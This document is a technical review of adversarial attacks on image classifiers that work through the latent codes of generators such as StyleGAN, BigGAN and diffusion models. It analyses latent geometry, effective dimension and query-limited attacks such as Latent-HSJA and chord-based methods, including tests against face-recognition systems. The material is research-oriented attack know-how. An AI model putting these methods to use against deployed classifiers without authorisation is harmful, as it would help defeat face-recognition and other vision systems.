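Overlap depends on how one describes the code. An attacker could define new features as combinations of the old ones, chosen so that M becomes diagonal at the current code. The M⁻¹a step would produce the same picture with either description. Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024) point out this invariance as an advantage of the method in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*. The plain gradient step and the per-feature weights do depend on the description, so those are the attacks that overlap can harm.

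### The image loss corrects for overlap too

The attack loop already corrects for coupling if the image loss acts on the code itself. Suppose the attacker minimises −a·Δz + λ ΔzᵀMΔz, the loop's combined loss for small changes, with squared pixel distance as the image loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2λMΔz = a, so the minimum is at Δz = M⁻¹a/(2λ). This direction gives the largest a·Δz for a given pixel distance, and the attacker can reach it by plain gradient steps without calculating M.

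In the second example, the first step raises only feature 1. The image loss then has a slope with respect to feature 2, because lowering feature 2 would undo some of the brightening, so later steps lower it until the ratio is 1 to −0.9. Overlap slows this attacker down, because plain gradient descent needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M. That eigenvalue ratio is 19 in this example and 100 in the first.

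Chen and colleagues' method lacks this correction because its image loss adjusts only the weights, so the prediction loss alone determines how the features change.

### Experiments with the corrected step

The M⁻¹a step comes from work on counterfactual explanations, which are altered inputs meant to show a person what would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. The search is nearly the same as in an attack, but a good explanation contains a real, visible change of class, which a good attack avoids.

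Pegios and colleagues used a VAE and stepped along M⁻¹ times the gradient, with an extra term in M that penalizes entering regions where the decoder is uncertain. They tested the method on tabular data, not images. In one task, they altered census records to change a classifier's prediction of whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 100 steps without constraints, the M⁻¹ method had moved the records an average of 0.79 in 2-norm and flipped 96 per cent of the predictions, while plain gradient steps had moved them 2.58 and flipped 99 per cent. After 50 steps, the flip rates were 70 per cent with M⁻¹ and 99 per cent without it, so the M⁻¹ method changed the records less but needed more steps to flip the predictions.

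Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) made the comparison on StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*. They searched for changes to the input codes that would flip a two-class classifier of animals, faces or plant leaves. The average pixel distances (2-norm) were as follows.

| Search method | Animals | Faces | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
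| Plain gradient, no image loss | 1.49 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| M⁻¹a step, no image loss | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Plain gradient with image loss | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The M⁻¹a step cut the distance by 11 to 13 per cent, while an ordinary image loss cut it by half to two thirds. The image loss did not make the search less successful. On the animal pictures, it flipped the classifier 98 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the M⁻¹a step and 92 per cent for the plain gradient. Zaher and colleagues count the image loss results as failures because the pictures they show fool the classifier without a meaningful change of class, though an attacker would consider that a success.

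This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap, because none of the methods used both the corrected step and a pixel loss. The M⁻¹a step limits how much each small move changes the image, but nothing keeps the code near its starting point, so many small moves can still end far away. The results still fit the calculation above. Plain gradients can find pictures much closer to the original when the loss includes the distance.

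### Where the calculation fails

The calculation holds for small changes, but an attack needs a change large enough to alter the victim's answer. If the effect of feature 1 depends on feature 2, both M and a change as the code moves, and a direction that was efficient at the start may become inefficient. Recomputing the gradient at every step helps, as long as M and a change gradually.

Coupling doesn't always hurt an attack. In *Hessian Geometry of Latent Space in Generative Models*, Lobashev, Guskov and colleagues (2025) studied two-dimensional slices through the codes of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise. They found regions, which they call phases, where the shortest path between two codes is nearly a straight line. At the boundaries between phases, the picture changes abruptly, and there seems to be no limit on how much a small step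 in the code can change it. Near such a boundary, M is a poor guide to how much a step across it will change the picture.

Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Sen and colleagues found that people tolerate much larger changes in contrast than in noise, but M weights both equally. The M⁻¹a step will therefore avoid slightly dimming the whole picture, which few people would notice, and may instead make a small change around the eyes that most people would notice.

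The same formula works with other distances. If the matrix G defines the distance for small changes to the image, the attacker can replace JᵀJ with JᵀGJ. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) does this with LPIPS, a distance based on the internal activations of an image-recognition network.

The choice of distance measure can change which attack looks best. On the animal pictures, Zaher and colleagues report an average LPIPS distance of 0.61 for the M⁻¹a step and 0.85 for the plain gradient with an image loss, while pixel distance ranks the two in the opposite order. But networks like the one behind LPIPS are open to adversarial attack, so an optimiser may find changes that get a low LPIPS distance even though a person would see them as large. Zaher and colleagues instead built their distance from a network trained to resist such attacks, which makes it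 harder to exploit but doesn't show that it matches human judgement.

### Path length and separability in StyleGAN

StyleGAN has more than one latent code, and the choice of code affects how entangled the features are. The user samples 512 numbers, z, from a normal distribution. An eight-layer mapping network turns them into another 512 numbers, w, which control every layer of the network that generates the image. Researchers call the two sets of possible codes Z and W.

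In *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) argue that some entanglement in Z is unavoidable, because the chance of drawing each combination of attributes has to match its frequency in the training photographs. If the photographs contain no long-haired men, for example, the generator has to bend the relation between code and image so that no part of Z produces them. W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of the bending.

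They proposed two measures to test this. Perceptual path length is the average amount by which the picture changes during a tiny move from one random code towards another:

l = E[ d(g(z(t)), g(z(t + ε))) / ε² ], with ε = 10⁻⁴

Here z(t) is a point on the path between the two codes, and d is a distance computed from an image-recognition network and fitted to human judgements of similarity. Because d is quadratic for small changes, l is approximately the average of vᵀMv, where v is the direction of the path and M uses d in place of squared pixel distance. A shorter path length means the picture changes more smoothly.

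Linear separability measures how well a flat boundary can divide the latent codes by attribute. Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 faces and labelled them with classifiers for 40 attributes, such as male or female. For each attribute, they kept the half with the most confident labels and fitted a linear boundary in the latent space. The score is exp(Σ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ)), where H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) is the uncertainty about attribute i that remains once you know which side of the boundary the code is on. A perfect score is 1, which means no uncertainty remains for any attribute.

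| Generator | Code | Path length, whole path | Path length, ends only | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, no mapping network | Z | 412.0 | 415.3 | 10.78 |
| Traditional, 8-layer mapping network | Z | 896.2 | 902.0 | 170.29 |
| Same network | W | 324.5 | 212.2 | 6.52 |
| StyleGAN, 8-layer mapping network | W | 234.0 | 195.9 | 3.79 |

Lower values are better in every column. The second and third rows give the fairest comparison of the two codes because they describe the same network. Its Z has nearly three times the path length of its W and a far worse separability score. The exponential in the score exaggerates the gap in separability, since the underlying sums of uncertainty are about 5.1 for Z and 1.9 for W. The column for the ends counts only moves that begin at one of the two random codes, because the mapping network may never produce the codes in the middle of a straight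 path in W.

Adding the mapping network more than doubled the path length in Z. An attacker who searches z, as Tang and colleagues did in July 2019, therefore works with a more entangled code than one who searches the mapping network's output, as Chen and colleagues did. This supports the suspicion that StyleGAN removed part of the obstacle for later attacks. Better image quality may also come with more entanglement, since quality kept improving while the path length slowly rose after training reached the full 1024×1024 size.

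However, neither path length nor separability detects overlap between features. If the features of W were replaced with arbitrary combinations of them, so that every pair overlapped heavily, a straight path between two codes would still pass through the same pictures and have the same path length. A flat boundary would also stay flat. Path length measures how smoothly the picture changes. Separability measures whether each attribute has a consistent direction, but that direction may involve all 512 features. *OOGAN* (2019) similarly argues that path length can't show whether a smooth change mixes several factors, and that a feature with no effect would get the best possible score.

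StyleGAN2 tackles the matrix M more directly. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a training penalty,

E[ (‖Jᵀy‖ − c)² ],

where y is an image of random noise and c is a running average of the lengths ‖Jᵀy‖. They show that with many dimensions the penalty is lowest when J is orthogonal up to a common scale, and M is then a multiple of the identity. If training achieved this, both worked examples would become irrelevant to StyleGAN2, because the plain gradient step in W would already be the best one. The penalty of Wei and colleagues is weaker in this respect, since it discourages overlap but lets some features move the image much further than others.

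The penalty reduced the path length for faces from 158.0 to 122.5. The finished StyleGAN2, which included other changes and a larger network, scored 145.0, compared with 212.1 for the original StyleGAN measured the same way. For cars, StyleGAN2 scored 415.5 and the original 1,484.5. These figures show a smoother generator, but for the reason just given they can't show how close M came to the identity, which can be determined from the eigenvalues of M.

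### Single channels in StyleSpace

*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020), by Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, examines which attributes each individual feature controls in StyleGAN2. Before w reaches a layer, a linear function turns it into style channels, numbers that each scale one of the layer's internal feature maps. A 1024×1024 generator has 9,088 style channels, which together form the space S. Wu and colleagues compared S with Z, W and W+. In W+, each of the 18 layers receives its own copy of w, and the attacker can change the copies separately. A W+ code has 9,216 numbers, as many as the StyleGAN code that Chen and colleagues attacked.

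They generated 500,000 faces, scored them for 40 attributes with classifiers, and dropped the attributes that were too rare or too common. They then trained models to predict the remaining attributes from the codes. One score, disentanglement, is high if each latent feature helps predict at most one attribute. Another, completeness, is high if each attribute depends on at most one feature. The maximum for both is 1.

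Disentanglement was 0.31 in Z, 0.54 in W and 0.75 in S, and completeness was 0.21, 0.57 and 0.87. In a separate comparison on other images, disentanglement was 0.54 in W+ and 0.63 in S, and completeness was 0.64 and 0.81. Unlike path length, these scores depend on the individual features, so they measure mixing. By this measure, the code that Chen and colleagues attacked isn't the least mixed one available in the generator, though they used the original StyleGAN and these figures are for StyleGAN2.

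Wu and colleagues also checked which part of the picture each channel changes. They computed the gradient of the image with respect to every channel for 1,000 faces and compared it with a map of regions such as hair, mouth and clothes. Of the face generator's 6,048 channels that act on feature maps, 1,871 consistently affected the same region. The car generator had 913 such channels out of 5,952, and the bedroom generator had 421 out of 5,376. The face generator's other 3,040 channels, which convert the feature maps into colours, all affected the whole picture.

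Control can be fine enough that separate channels determine whether an ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. For 16 of 26 attributes, including grey hair, Wu and colleagues found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself. They found no such channel for the other ten, including high cheekbones, chubbiness and youth, which usually come with other visible changes.

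Wu and colleagues didn't calculate overlap, but their local channels give some evidence about it. If one channel changes only the hair and another only the mouth, their image changes share almost no pixels, and the corresponding entry of M is close to zero. This reasoning doesn't apply to two channels that act on the same region, and about a fifth of the local channels act on the hair. We can infer even less about the 4,177 feature-map channels that have no consistent region. Overlap therefore remains possible for much of S, despite the high scores.

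An attacker who starts from a real photograph must also find a code that reproduces it, and a closer match can make the edits look less natural. Wu and colleagues found the closest matches in S, followed by W+ and then W. When they edited the pictures through those codes, the order was reversed, with the most natural results in W and the least natural in S. With more numbers to adjust, the search can reproduce a photograph using a code unlike any that the generator normally receives, and changes to such a code tend to produce visible flaws. To reduce this problem, they trained an encoder to supply a starting code in S and ran only 50 search steps from there instead of a few thousand.

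## Do more features make an attack harder?

A longer code gives an attacker more numbers to adjust, so it can reproduce a photograph more closely. Chen and colleagues nevertheless count the number of features as an obstacle. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, object instead that a generator's code gives the attacker too few dimensions. Whether more features make an attack harder depends partly on the attacker's access. An attacker with gradients can ignore a useless feature, but one who sees only the victim model's answers has to use queries to discover that it is useless.

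### Counting features

| Generator and image | Latent features | Pixel values | Pixel values per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 28×28 grey digit | 20 | 784 | 39 |
| StyleGAN, 1024×1024 face | 9,216 | 3,145,728 | 341 |
| BigGAN, 512×512 photograph | 128 | 786,432 | 6,144 |

BigGAN doesn't fit the pattern that Chen and colleagues draw from the digit and the StyleGAN face. Its image has about 1,000 times as many pixel values as the digit but only six times as many features, not counting the class label. Compared with the StyleGAN face, the BigGAN image has a quarter of the pixel values and 1/72 of the features. If the number of features caused the distortion, the attack should have distorted BigGAN's images far less than StyleGAN's, but the distortion was of the same magnitude. The tasks and victim models also differed, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

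StyleGAN's high feature count comes from the choice of latent code. An attacker who changes w controls 512 features, while one who separately changes the copies of w in the 18 layers controls 9,216. The generator has 18 layers because it uses two for each image size, and the sizes double from 4×4 up to 1024×1024. A version that stopped at 256×256 would have 14 layers and 7,168 features. The count therefore grows slowly with resolution. Going from 256×256 to 1024×1024 multiplies the number of pixels by 16 but adds only 29 per cent to the number of features.

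Pixel attacks also show that having many features isn't enough to make an attack harder. A pixel attack on the StyleGAN face adjusts all 3,145,728 pixel values, and Chen and colleagues agree that such attacks are no harder on large images. In a pixel attack, the image-cost matrix M is the identity, so every "feature" has the same image cost and none overlap. A large number of features can make an attack harder only if their image costs are uneven or their effects overlap.

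### Effective dimension

Moving in most directions from a typical code hardly changes the picture. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce measured how many directions matter. They took a random code z₀ and computed the squared LPIPS distance between g(z₀) and g(z) as a function of z, which is zero at z₀ and curves upwards around it. The Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the function curves in each direction at z₀. Apart from a constant factor, this matrix is M with LPIPS in place of pixel distance. On three of the generators they also tried pixel distance and SSIM, and the entries of the resulting matrices correlated with those from LPIPS at 0.94 to 0.99.

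Each eigenvector of the matrix is a direction in the code, and its eigenvalue is the squared image change per unit step in that direction, for small steps. Wang and Ponce counted how many of the largest eigenvalues it took to reach 99 per cent of the total, at 100 to 1,000 random codes for each of seven image generators. Most of their results are below, where Z and W are StyleGAN's codes before and after the mapping network.

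| Generator | Code length | Directions for 99% | Directions for 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, clothes, 64×64 | 120 | 17 | 35 |
| FC6GAN, general images | 4,096 | 297 | 502 |
| BigGAN, objects, 256×256 | 256 | 10 | 53 |
| Progressive GAN, faces, 256×256 | 512 | 57 | 167 |
| StyleGAN, faces, 256×256, Z | 512 | 12 | 27 |
| StyleGAN, faces, 256×256, W | 512 | 124 | 355 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 256×256, Z | 512 | 13 | 28 |
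| StyleGAN2, faces, 512×512, Z | 512 | 7 | 17 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 256×256, W | 512 | 157 | 350 |
| StyleGAN2, faces, 512×512, W | 512 | 153 | 345 |

The BigGAN code here includes 128 numbers that describe the object's class. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, and FC6GAN rebuilds images from the internal activations of a classifier.

The two StyleGAN2 face models come closest to testing the effect of resolution. The larger model generates images with four times as many pixels, but its effective dimension is lower in Z and almost the same in W. The smaller model also has narrower layers, so the two differ in more than image size, but there is no sign that higher-resolution faces need more directions.

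The table also shows that StyleGAN2's training penalty left much of the unevenness in place. The penalty is lowest when M is a multiple of the identity, in which case reaching 99 per cent would take 507 of the 512 directions. StyleGAN2 needs about 155 in W, and the original StyleGAN, without the penalty, needs 124. Wang and Ponce suggest that random directions hide the unevenness. The image change along a random direction averages over all the eigenvalues. With 512 dimensions, the variance of this average is only 1/257 of the variance of the eigenvalues, so a penalty based on random directions can correct little of the unevenness.

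The effective dimension depends heavily on the cut-off. In W, raising the cut-off from 99 to 99.9 per cent more than doubles it. A direction below the cut-off can still matter, particularly to an attacker, who wants the picture to change as little as possible. Wang and Ponce showed 185 people pictures before and after changes along various directions. Only 48.5 per cent of participants reported any change when the code moved along the ten directions with the smallest eigenvalues, while 93.5 per cent did for the ten with the largest, although those steps were five to ten times smaller.

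The important directions are also similar from one code to another. Wang and Ponce took the eigenvectors at one code, calculated how much the image changed along them at another, and correlated the results with the second code's own eigenvalues on a log scale. The average correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN, 0.87 to 0.90 for W in the StyleGAN models and 0.62 to 0.73 for Z. An attacker could therefore average M over some sample codes and use that average throughout the attack. This may not work for diffusion models, where Lobashev and colleagues found abrupt changes in the geometry of the latent space. Wang and Ponce also didn't measure the 9,216-number code that Chen and colleagues attacked.

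### Adding a feature to a white-box attack

Suppose an attacker controls a set S of latent features and has to leave the others at their starting values. Let D(S) be the lowest distortion at which some allowed code fools the victim. Now give the attacker one more feature. Every code that was available before is still available, because the attacker can leave the new feature alone. The lowest distortion therefore can't rise:

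D(T) ≤ D(S) whenever T contains S.

This holds for any generator, victim and distortion measure, however strongly the features are coupled. It does not compare one generator with another or show whether a search will find the best code.

For small changes and pixel distance, we can also work out how much an extra feature helps. The previous section gave the lowest squared distance for a gain of 1 as 1/(aᵀM⁻¹a). Substituting a = Jᵀ∇f and M = JᵀJ turns the lowest distance into

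1 / ‖P∇f‖,

where ∇f is the gradient of the victim's score with respect to the pixels, and P keeps only the part of it that some combination of latent features can produce. A new feature can enlarge this part or leave it unchanged. A pixel attack can use all of ∇f, so its lowest distance is 1/‖∇f‖, which no feature-space attack can beat by this measure.

The formula no longer contains the eigenvalues of M, so a direction that barely changes the image can help as much as any other if the attacker takes a large enough step. But Wang and Ponce found that the eigenvalues span five to ten orders of magnitude, so steps along the weakest directions would have to be hundreds to many thousands of times longer than steps along the strongest. The approximation for small changes would fail long before that, so in practice the attacker can use only some of the code.

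If ∇f pointed in a random direction in the space of n pixel values, k features would capture about √(k/n) of its length. The feature-space attack would then have to move the image √(n/k) times as far as a pixel attack, or about 6 times as far for the digit, 18 for StyleGAN and 78 for BigGAN. By this estimate, BigGAN's short code makes the attack harder. The estimate is crude, because real gradients aren't random and a victim model that shrinks its input responds mainly to coarse changes, which generators can make easily.

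Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, measured both distances on small images. They used DCGAN generators with 100 features to attack classifiers of house numbers and of CIFAR-10 photographs. These images have 3,072 pixel values, so the random estimate would be 5.5. Depending on the classifier, the smallest change needed to alter the label of a quarter of the images was between 2 and 30 times as large when it had to go through the generator as when the pixels could be changed freely.

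They also proved a result about the length of the code. Suppose the codes come from a standard normal distribution and no class accounts for more than half of them. Then, for any classifier, the share of codes that lie within a distance η of a code with a different label is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/2).

At η = 2 this is 83 per cent. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, but a typical code with d features has length √d. A distance of 2 is 45 per cent of the typical length for a code with 20 features and 9 per cent for one with 512. Relative to its length, a code with more features is easier to push across a class boundary. For the house numbers, a change of about 0.6 per cent of the code's typical length was enough for a quarter of the images.

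However, the theorem covers every way of labelling the images, including how people label them, so the nearby code may produce a picture that really belongs to another class, which is no use to an attacker. The theorem also limits only the change to the code. If the image moves at most L for each unit of change in the code, it moves at most 2L in total, but L might grow as the code gets longer. Fawzi and colleagues in fact argue that if people are hard to fool with small changes, no generator of realistic images can be both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

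### When the search is badly scaled

An extra feature can't raise the lowest possible distortion, but it can lead the search to an attack with more distortion. Suppose an attacker starts with one good feature, where a unit step raises the victim's score by 1 and moves the image a distance of 1. The attacker then adds 99 poor features that don't overlap. A unit step in any of these raises the score by only 0.1 and moves the image a distance of 10.

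A plain gradient step changes each feature in proportion to its effect on the score, so it moves the good feature by 1 and each of the others by 0.1. The score rises by 1 + 99 × 0.01 = 1.99, and the image moves √(1 + 99) = 10. When the step is scaled down so that the score rises by only 1, the image moves about 5.0, five times as far as with the good feature alone. The best step for the same gain moves it 0.995.

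This example is a fair version of what Chen and colleagues describe. None of the poor features does much harm by itself, but together they spoil the image. Having 99 poor features is close to the worst case here. With 10,000, their small gains would add up, and the gradient step would move the image by only 0.99.

An image loss that acts on the code would correct the problem with enough steps, but with eigenvalue ratios of 100,000 or more, plain gradient descent won't converge in the steps the attacker can take. It may still correct errors along the strongest directions early on, and these damage the picture most.

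Many attackers use Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each feature separately. Adam can handle features that change the image by different amounts, but it can't correct for overlap between them. Wang and Ponce tested the effect of this overlap by rotating the code so that its axes lined up with the eigenvectors of the average matrix, which removes most of the overlap. They then used Adam to find codes that reproduced given photographs.

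For BigGAN, the rotation reduced the average LPIPS distance to the photograph from 0.189 to 0.162, or by 14 per cent. It cut the distance by 11 to 14 per cent for Progressive GAN, but by only 2 to 3 per cent for a StyleGAN model with 1024×1024 output. When the target was an image that Progressive GAN had generated, the rotation made the match worse. These experiments involved inversion, with no victim model, but the search is much like that of an attack. They suggest that overlap hinders a gradient search, and that it does so less in StyleGAN than in the other two models.

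### The cost of queries

An attacker who can't compute gradients has to estimate them. Suppose the victim returns probabilities. The attacker can change the code slightly in a random direction, see how much the probability of the correct class changes, and repeat. The average of the directions, each weighted by its effect, is an estimate of the gradient. With q random directions and d features, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

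√( q / (q + d + 1) ).

A cosine of 1 means the estimate points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means it is useless. With 100 random directions, the cosine is 0.66 for BigGAN's 128 features, 0.40 for a 512-number StyleGAN code, 0.10 for the 9,216-number code and 0.006 for the 3,145,728 pixel values. For long codes, the number of queries needed to keep the same accuracy is proportional to the number of features.

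Extra features therefore make a query-only attack harder, unless the attacker can tell in advance which ones to ignore. The generator can help identify them, because the attacker can run it as often as needed without querying the victim. Wang and Ponce used a generator this way on a similar problem, searching FC6GAN's codes without gradients for images that strongly activate a chosen unit in the classifier AlexNet. They cut the search from 4,096 dimensions to the 500 directions that change the image most, which account for about 99.9 per cent of the image change, and still reached the same activation.

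Even the longest code in these examples is far shorter than the list of pixels, so a query-only attacker who works through a generator should make faster progress at first than one who works on pixels. But the generator can't make every possible change to the image, so a pixel attack with enough queries should eventually find an adversarial image closer to the original.

### Latent-HSJA

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, tested such an attack on 1024×1024 faces. Their method, Latent-HSJA, needs only the victim model's top label. It runs an existing pixel attack, HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), on the 18 × 512 latent code of StyleGAN2. The attacker has a source photograph, which the final image should resemble, and a photograph of another person, whom the victim model should identify in the final image.

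1. A trained encoder converts both photographs into codes, w_src and w_trg. The victim has to give each generated face the same label as the original photograph.
2. The attack starts at w_trg, where the victim already gives the wanted label.
3. A binary search along the line from there towards w_src finds the point where the label is about to change.
4. The attacker makes small random changes to the code at this point and queries the victim on each resulting image. Averaging the changes, with a plus sign for those that keep the wanted label and a minus sign for the others, gives a direction that leads back into the wanted class.
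5. The attacker takes a step in that direction and searches towards w_src again. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the queries run out.

The image keeps the label the attacker wants throughout, so the success rate is 100 per cent by design. The attack is therefore judged by how closely the final face resembles the source. Na and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, where lower is better, and with SIM, a similarity score from a face-recognition network, where higher is better. The attacked network recognised 307 celebrities from images shrunk to 256×256.

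| Queries | Pixel HSJA, SIM | Latent-HSJA, SIM | Pixel HSJA, LPIPS | Latent-HSJA, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

As expected, Latent-HSJA is well ahead at first, and the pixel attack overtakes it between 5,000 and 20,000 queries. The latent attack improves very little over the last 10,000 queries.

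Inversion error can't explain why Latent-HSJA levels off, because Na and colleagues compared each attacked face with the generator's reconstruction of the source, not with the photograph. StyleGAN2 may be unable to make the changes that would fool the victim at a lower distortion. Latent-HSJA also minimises the wrong distance. It looks for the code closest to w_src and weights every feature equally, which treats M as the identity. Na and colleagues noticed that some results looked poor even though the codes were close. If the distance had included M, the same 9,216 features might have given a better image.

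They also attacked Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, which covers more than 10,000 people, with permission. At a tenth of a cent per query, 20,000 queries cost about $20. Over five random pairs of celebrities, the average SIM was 0.694 and the average LPIPS was 0.125, so the faces were much further from their sources than in the main experiment.

### Latent Geometric Chords

Khine and colleagues attribute Latent-HSJA's limits to inversion error and the small number of dimensions in the latent code. If the code has k numbers, the images it can produce form a surface with at most k dimensions in a pixel space with many more. They argue that this surface often misses the adversarial images close to the photograph.

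Their remedy is to stop using the generated image directly. Let x₀ be the photograph and zₛ its code. For any other code z, they submit

x = x₀ + g(z) − g(zₛ).

The difference between the two generated images is a chord, a straight line between two points on the surface. Khine and colleagues prove that the set of all chords has at most 2k dimensions, and conclude that their method searches a space of up to 2k dimensions.

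The proof is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion. It gives only an upper limit, and it lets both ends of the chord vary. In an actual attack, zₛ is the code of the source photograph and stays fixed, so only the k numbers in z can change. The formula can be written as g(z) + (x₀ − g(zₛ)), where the part in brackets is constant. The method therefore moves the whole surface so that it passes through the photograph, without changing the surface's shape or dimension. The generator's Jacobian and M also stay the same.

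Moving the surface is still useful because it removes the inversion error, so at z = zₛ the submitted image is exactly the photograph. When Khine and colleagues skipped this step and used the decoder's image directly, the results were blurred and the colours were wrong.

The search also differs from that of Latent-HSJA and comes from a pixel attack called CGBA. After estimating the direction into the adversarial region, the attacker draws a semicircle whose diameter runs from zₛ to the current boundary point, then looks for the boundary along it. Every point on the semicircle is at least as close to zₛ as the current one, so no step can move the code farther from zₛ. The code comes from an autoencoder trained on ImageNet photographs of all kinds, rather than a face generator.

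On a celebrity-recognition task like the one above, the chord attack reached an LPIPS of 0.073 after 1,000 queries and 0.003 after 10,000. Latent-HSJA reached 0.119 and 0.053, figures that Khine and colleagues took unchanged from the 2022 results. They also compare SIM scores, but they describe SIM as structural similarity, whereas Na and colleagues used a face-recognition network. The Latent-HSJA figures already exclude inversion error, and the number of free dimensions isn't doubled, so most of the improvement probably comes from the different latent code or the semicircular search. An autoencoder that can rebuild any photograph can make many changes that a face generator can't. That would support the complaint about too few dimensions, but not the claim to have doubled them.

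The chord attack isn't always ahead early on. On a male-or-female classifier, its LPIPS after 1,000 queries was 0.111, compared with 0.052 for Latent-HSJA. By 10,000 queries it was 0.010, compared with 0.037.

On ImageNet photographs, how the chord attack compares with pixel attacks depends on the task. In targeted attacks on ResNet-50, the average 2-norm after 10,000 queries was 12.8 for the chord attack, 21.6 for pixel HSJA and 77.9 for CGBA. The sixfold reduction that Khine and colleagues highlight is relative to CGBA, the weakest of the three. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, the chord attack was ahead of CGBA after 1,000 queries (11.0 against 13.2) but behind after 10,000 (3.1 against 1.7). Na and colleagues found the same crossover with faces.

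### All features at once or one at a time

The amount of information in each answer can matter more than the number of queries. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Latent-HSJA on the latent code of a diffusion model. ResNet-50 still classified 37.9 per cent of the attacked images correctly after 360 queries per image, and 45.2 per cent after 7,200. The attack got worse because it places images right on the boundary between two labels, where rounding the pixel values to save the file often restores the correct label. An attack that used ResNet-50's probabilities rather than only its labels cut accuracy to 20.8 per cent with 360 queries and 10.3 per cent with 720.

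Chen, Cheng and colleagues also compared six ways of using the probabilities on eleven victim models, whose average accuracy on the original images was 89.4 per cent. With 720 queries per image, the three best methods changed every latent feature in each query and lowered the average to between 12.1 and 14.3 per cent. SimBA, which changes one feature at a time, lowered it only to 70.8 per cent. When queries are scarce, an attacker who tests features one by one can try only a small part of the code. However, SimBA picks its features at random, so the comparison doesn't show how well an attacker would do if they knew which features to change.

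## Can the attack learn which features to change?

SimBA picks features at random because it has no information about which ones matter. Gradients provide that information, and Chen and colleagues proposed using them during the attack to find effective features, meaning those that change the victim's output a lot while distorting the image little. They call the method Attack by Identifying Effective Features (AIEF). In October 2020 the group revised the preprint and renamed it *HRFA* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2020). *HRFA* leaves out both the learned weights and the explanation about coupled features, but still attacks 1024×1024 faces.

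### A weight and a change for every feature

AIEF keeps two numbers for each latent feature, a proposed change Δz and a weight σ. The attacked image is

x = dec( z + (σ/Σσ) · Δz )

where dec is the generator, the dot multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and Σσ is the sum of all the weights. Every weight starts at 1 and every change at 0. The attack then alternates between two kinds of step:

- With σ fixed, it adjusts Δz to lower the prediction loss.
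- With Δz fixed, it adjusts σ to lower the image loss.

Dividing by Σσ stops the image loss from shrinking every weight towards zero, which would restore the original picture and cancel the attack. After the division, multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, so the image loss can only move weight from some features to others.

The chain rule shows which features lose weight. Let cₖ = Δzₖ · ∂L_img/∂zₖ, which is roughly what feature k's full proposed change would add to the image loss, and let c̄ be the weighted average of these contributions. Then

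∂L_img/∂σₖ = (cₖ − c̄) / Σσ.

As long as Σσ is positive, a feature whose contribution to the distortion is above average loses weight, and one below average gains it.

The victim model doesn't appear in this formula. A feature that has no effect on the picture contributes zero, which is below average, so its weight goes up even though changing it can't fool the victim. A high weight therefore means only that a feature is harmless to the picture, while an "effective" feature is also supposed to help fool the victim. That second part has to come from Δz, but Chen and colleagues rank features by σ. StyleGAN has many nearly harmless directions, so this could matter in practice. The image loss can also partly cancel the attack by moving weight onto such features, despite the normalisation.

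### What can the weights add?

The weights don't let the attacker produce any new images. If some combination of σ and Δz changes the code by u, an attacker without weights can produce the same image by setting Δz = u. The lowest possible distortion is therefore the same with or without weights. If the weights help, it must be because they lead the search to a better solution within the available steps.

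Writing a change as a product of two numbers can have that effect. Zhao, Yang and He (2019), in *Implicit Regularization via Hadamard Product Over-Parametrization in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, studied a simpler problem, finding coefficients β that satisfy Xβ = y when there are more coefficients than equations. Ordinary gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest 2-norm, which tends to use many coefficients. They instead wrote each coefficient as βⱼ = gⱼlⱼ and ran gradient descent on g and l together from near zero. The gradient for gⱼ is the ordinary one multiplied by lⱼ, so a coefficient that has begun to grow grows faster, while the unimportant ones stay near zero. Under certain conditions on X, gradient descent ends near the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which usually has few large entries.

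Intuitively, if descent favours small values of g and l, it also favours a small sum of |βⱼ|, because gⱼ² + lⱼ² is never less than 2|gⱼlⱼ|. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (2025) describes the same preference for sparse solutions in related models, provided the starting values are small enough.

The result doesn't apply to AIEF, so AIEF may not pick out a few features in the same way. Its weights start at 1, and it updates the two factors using different losses. It also uses Adam, which rescales each gradient by its recent size and so removes most of the effect of the extra factor.

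The weights also don't properly handle overlapping features, where the best attack may have to move a feature against its own gradient. AIEF doesn't keep σ positive, so a weight can pass through zero and reverse the accumulated change. But the gradient for Δzₖ contains the same weight, so the two minus signs cancel and the next prediction step pushes the feature back in its original direction.

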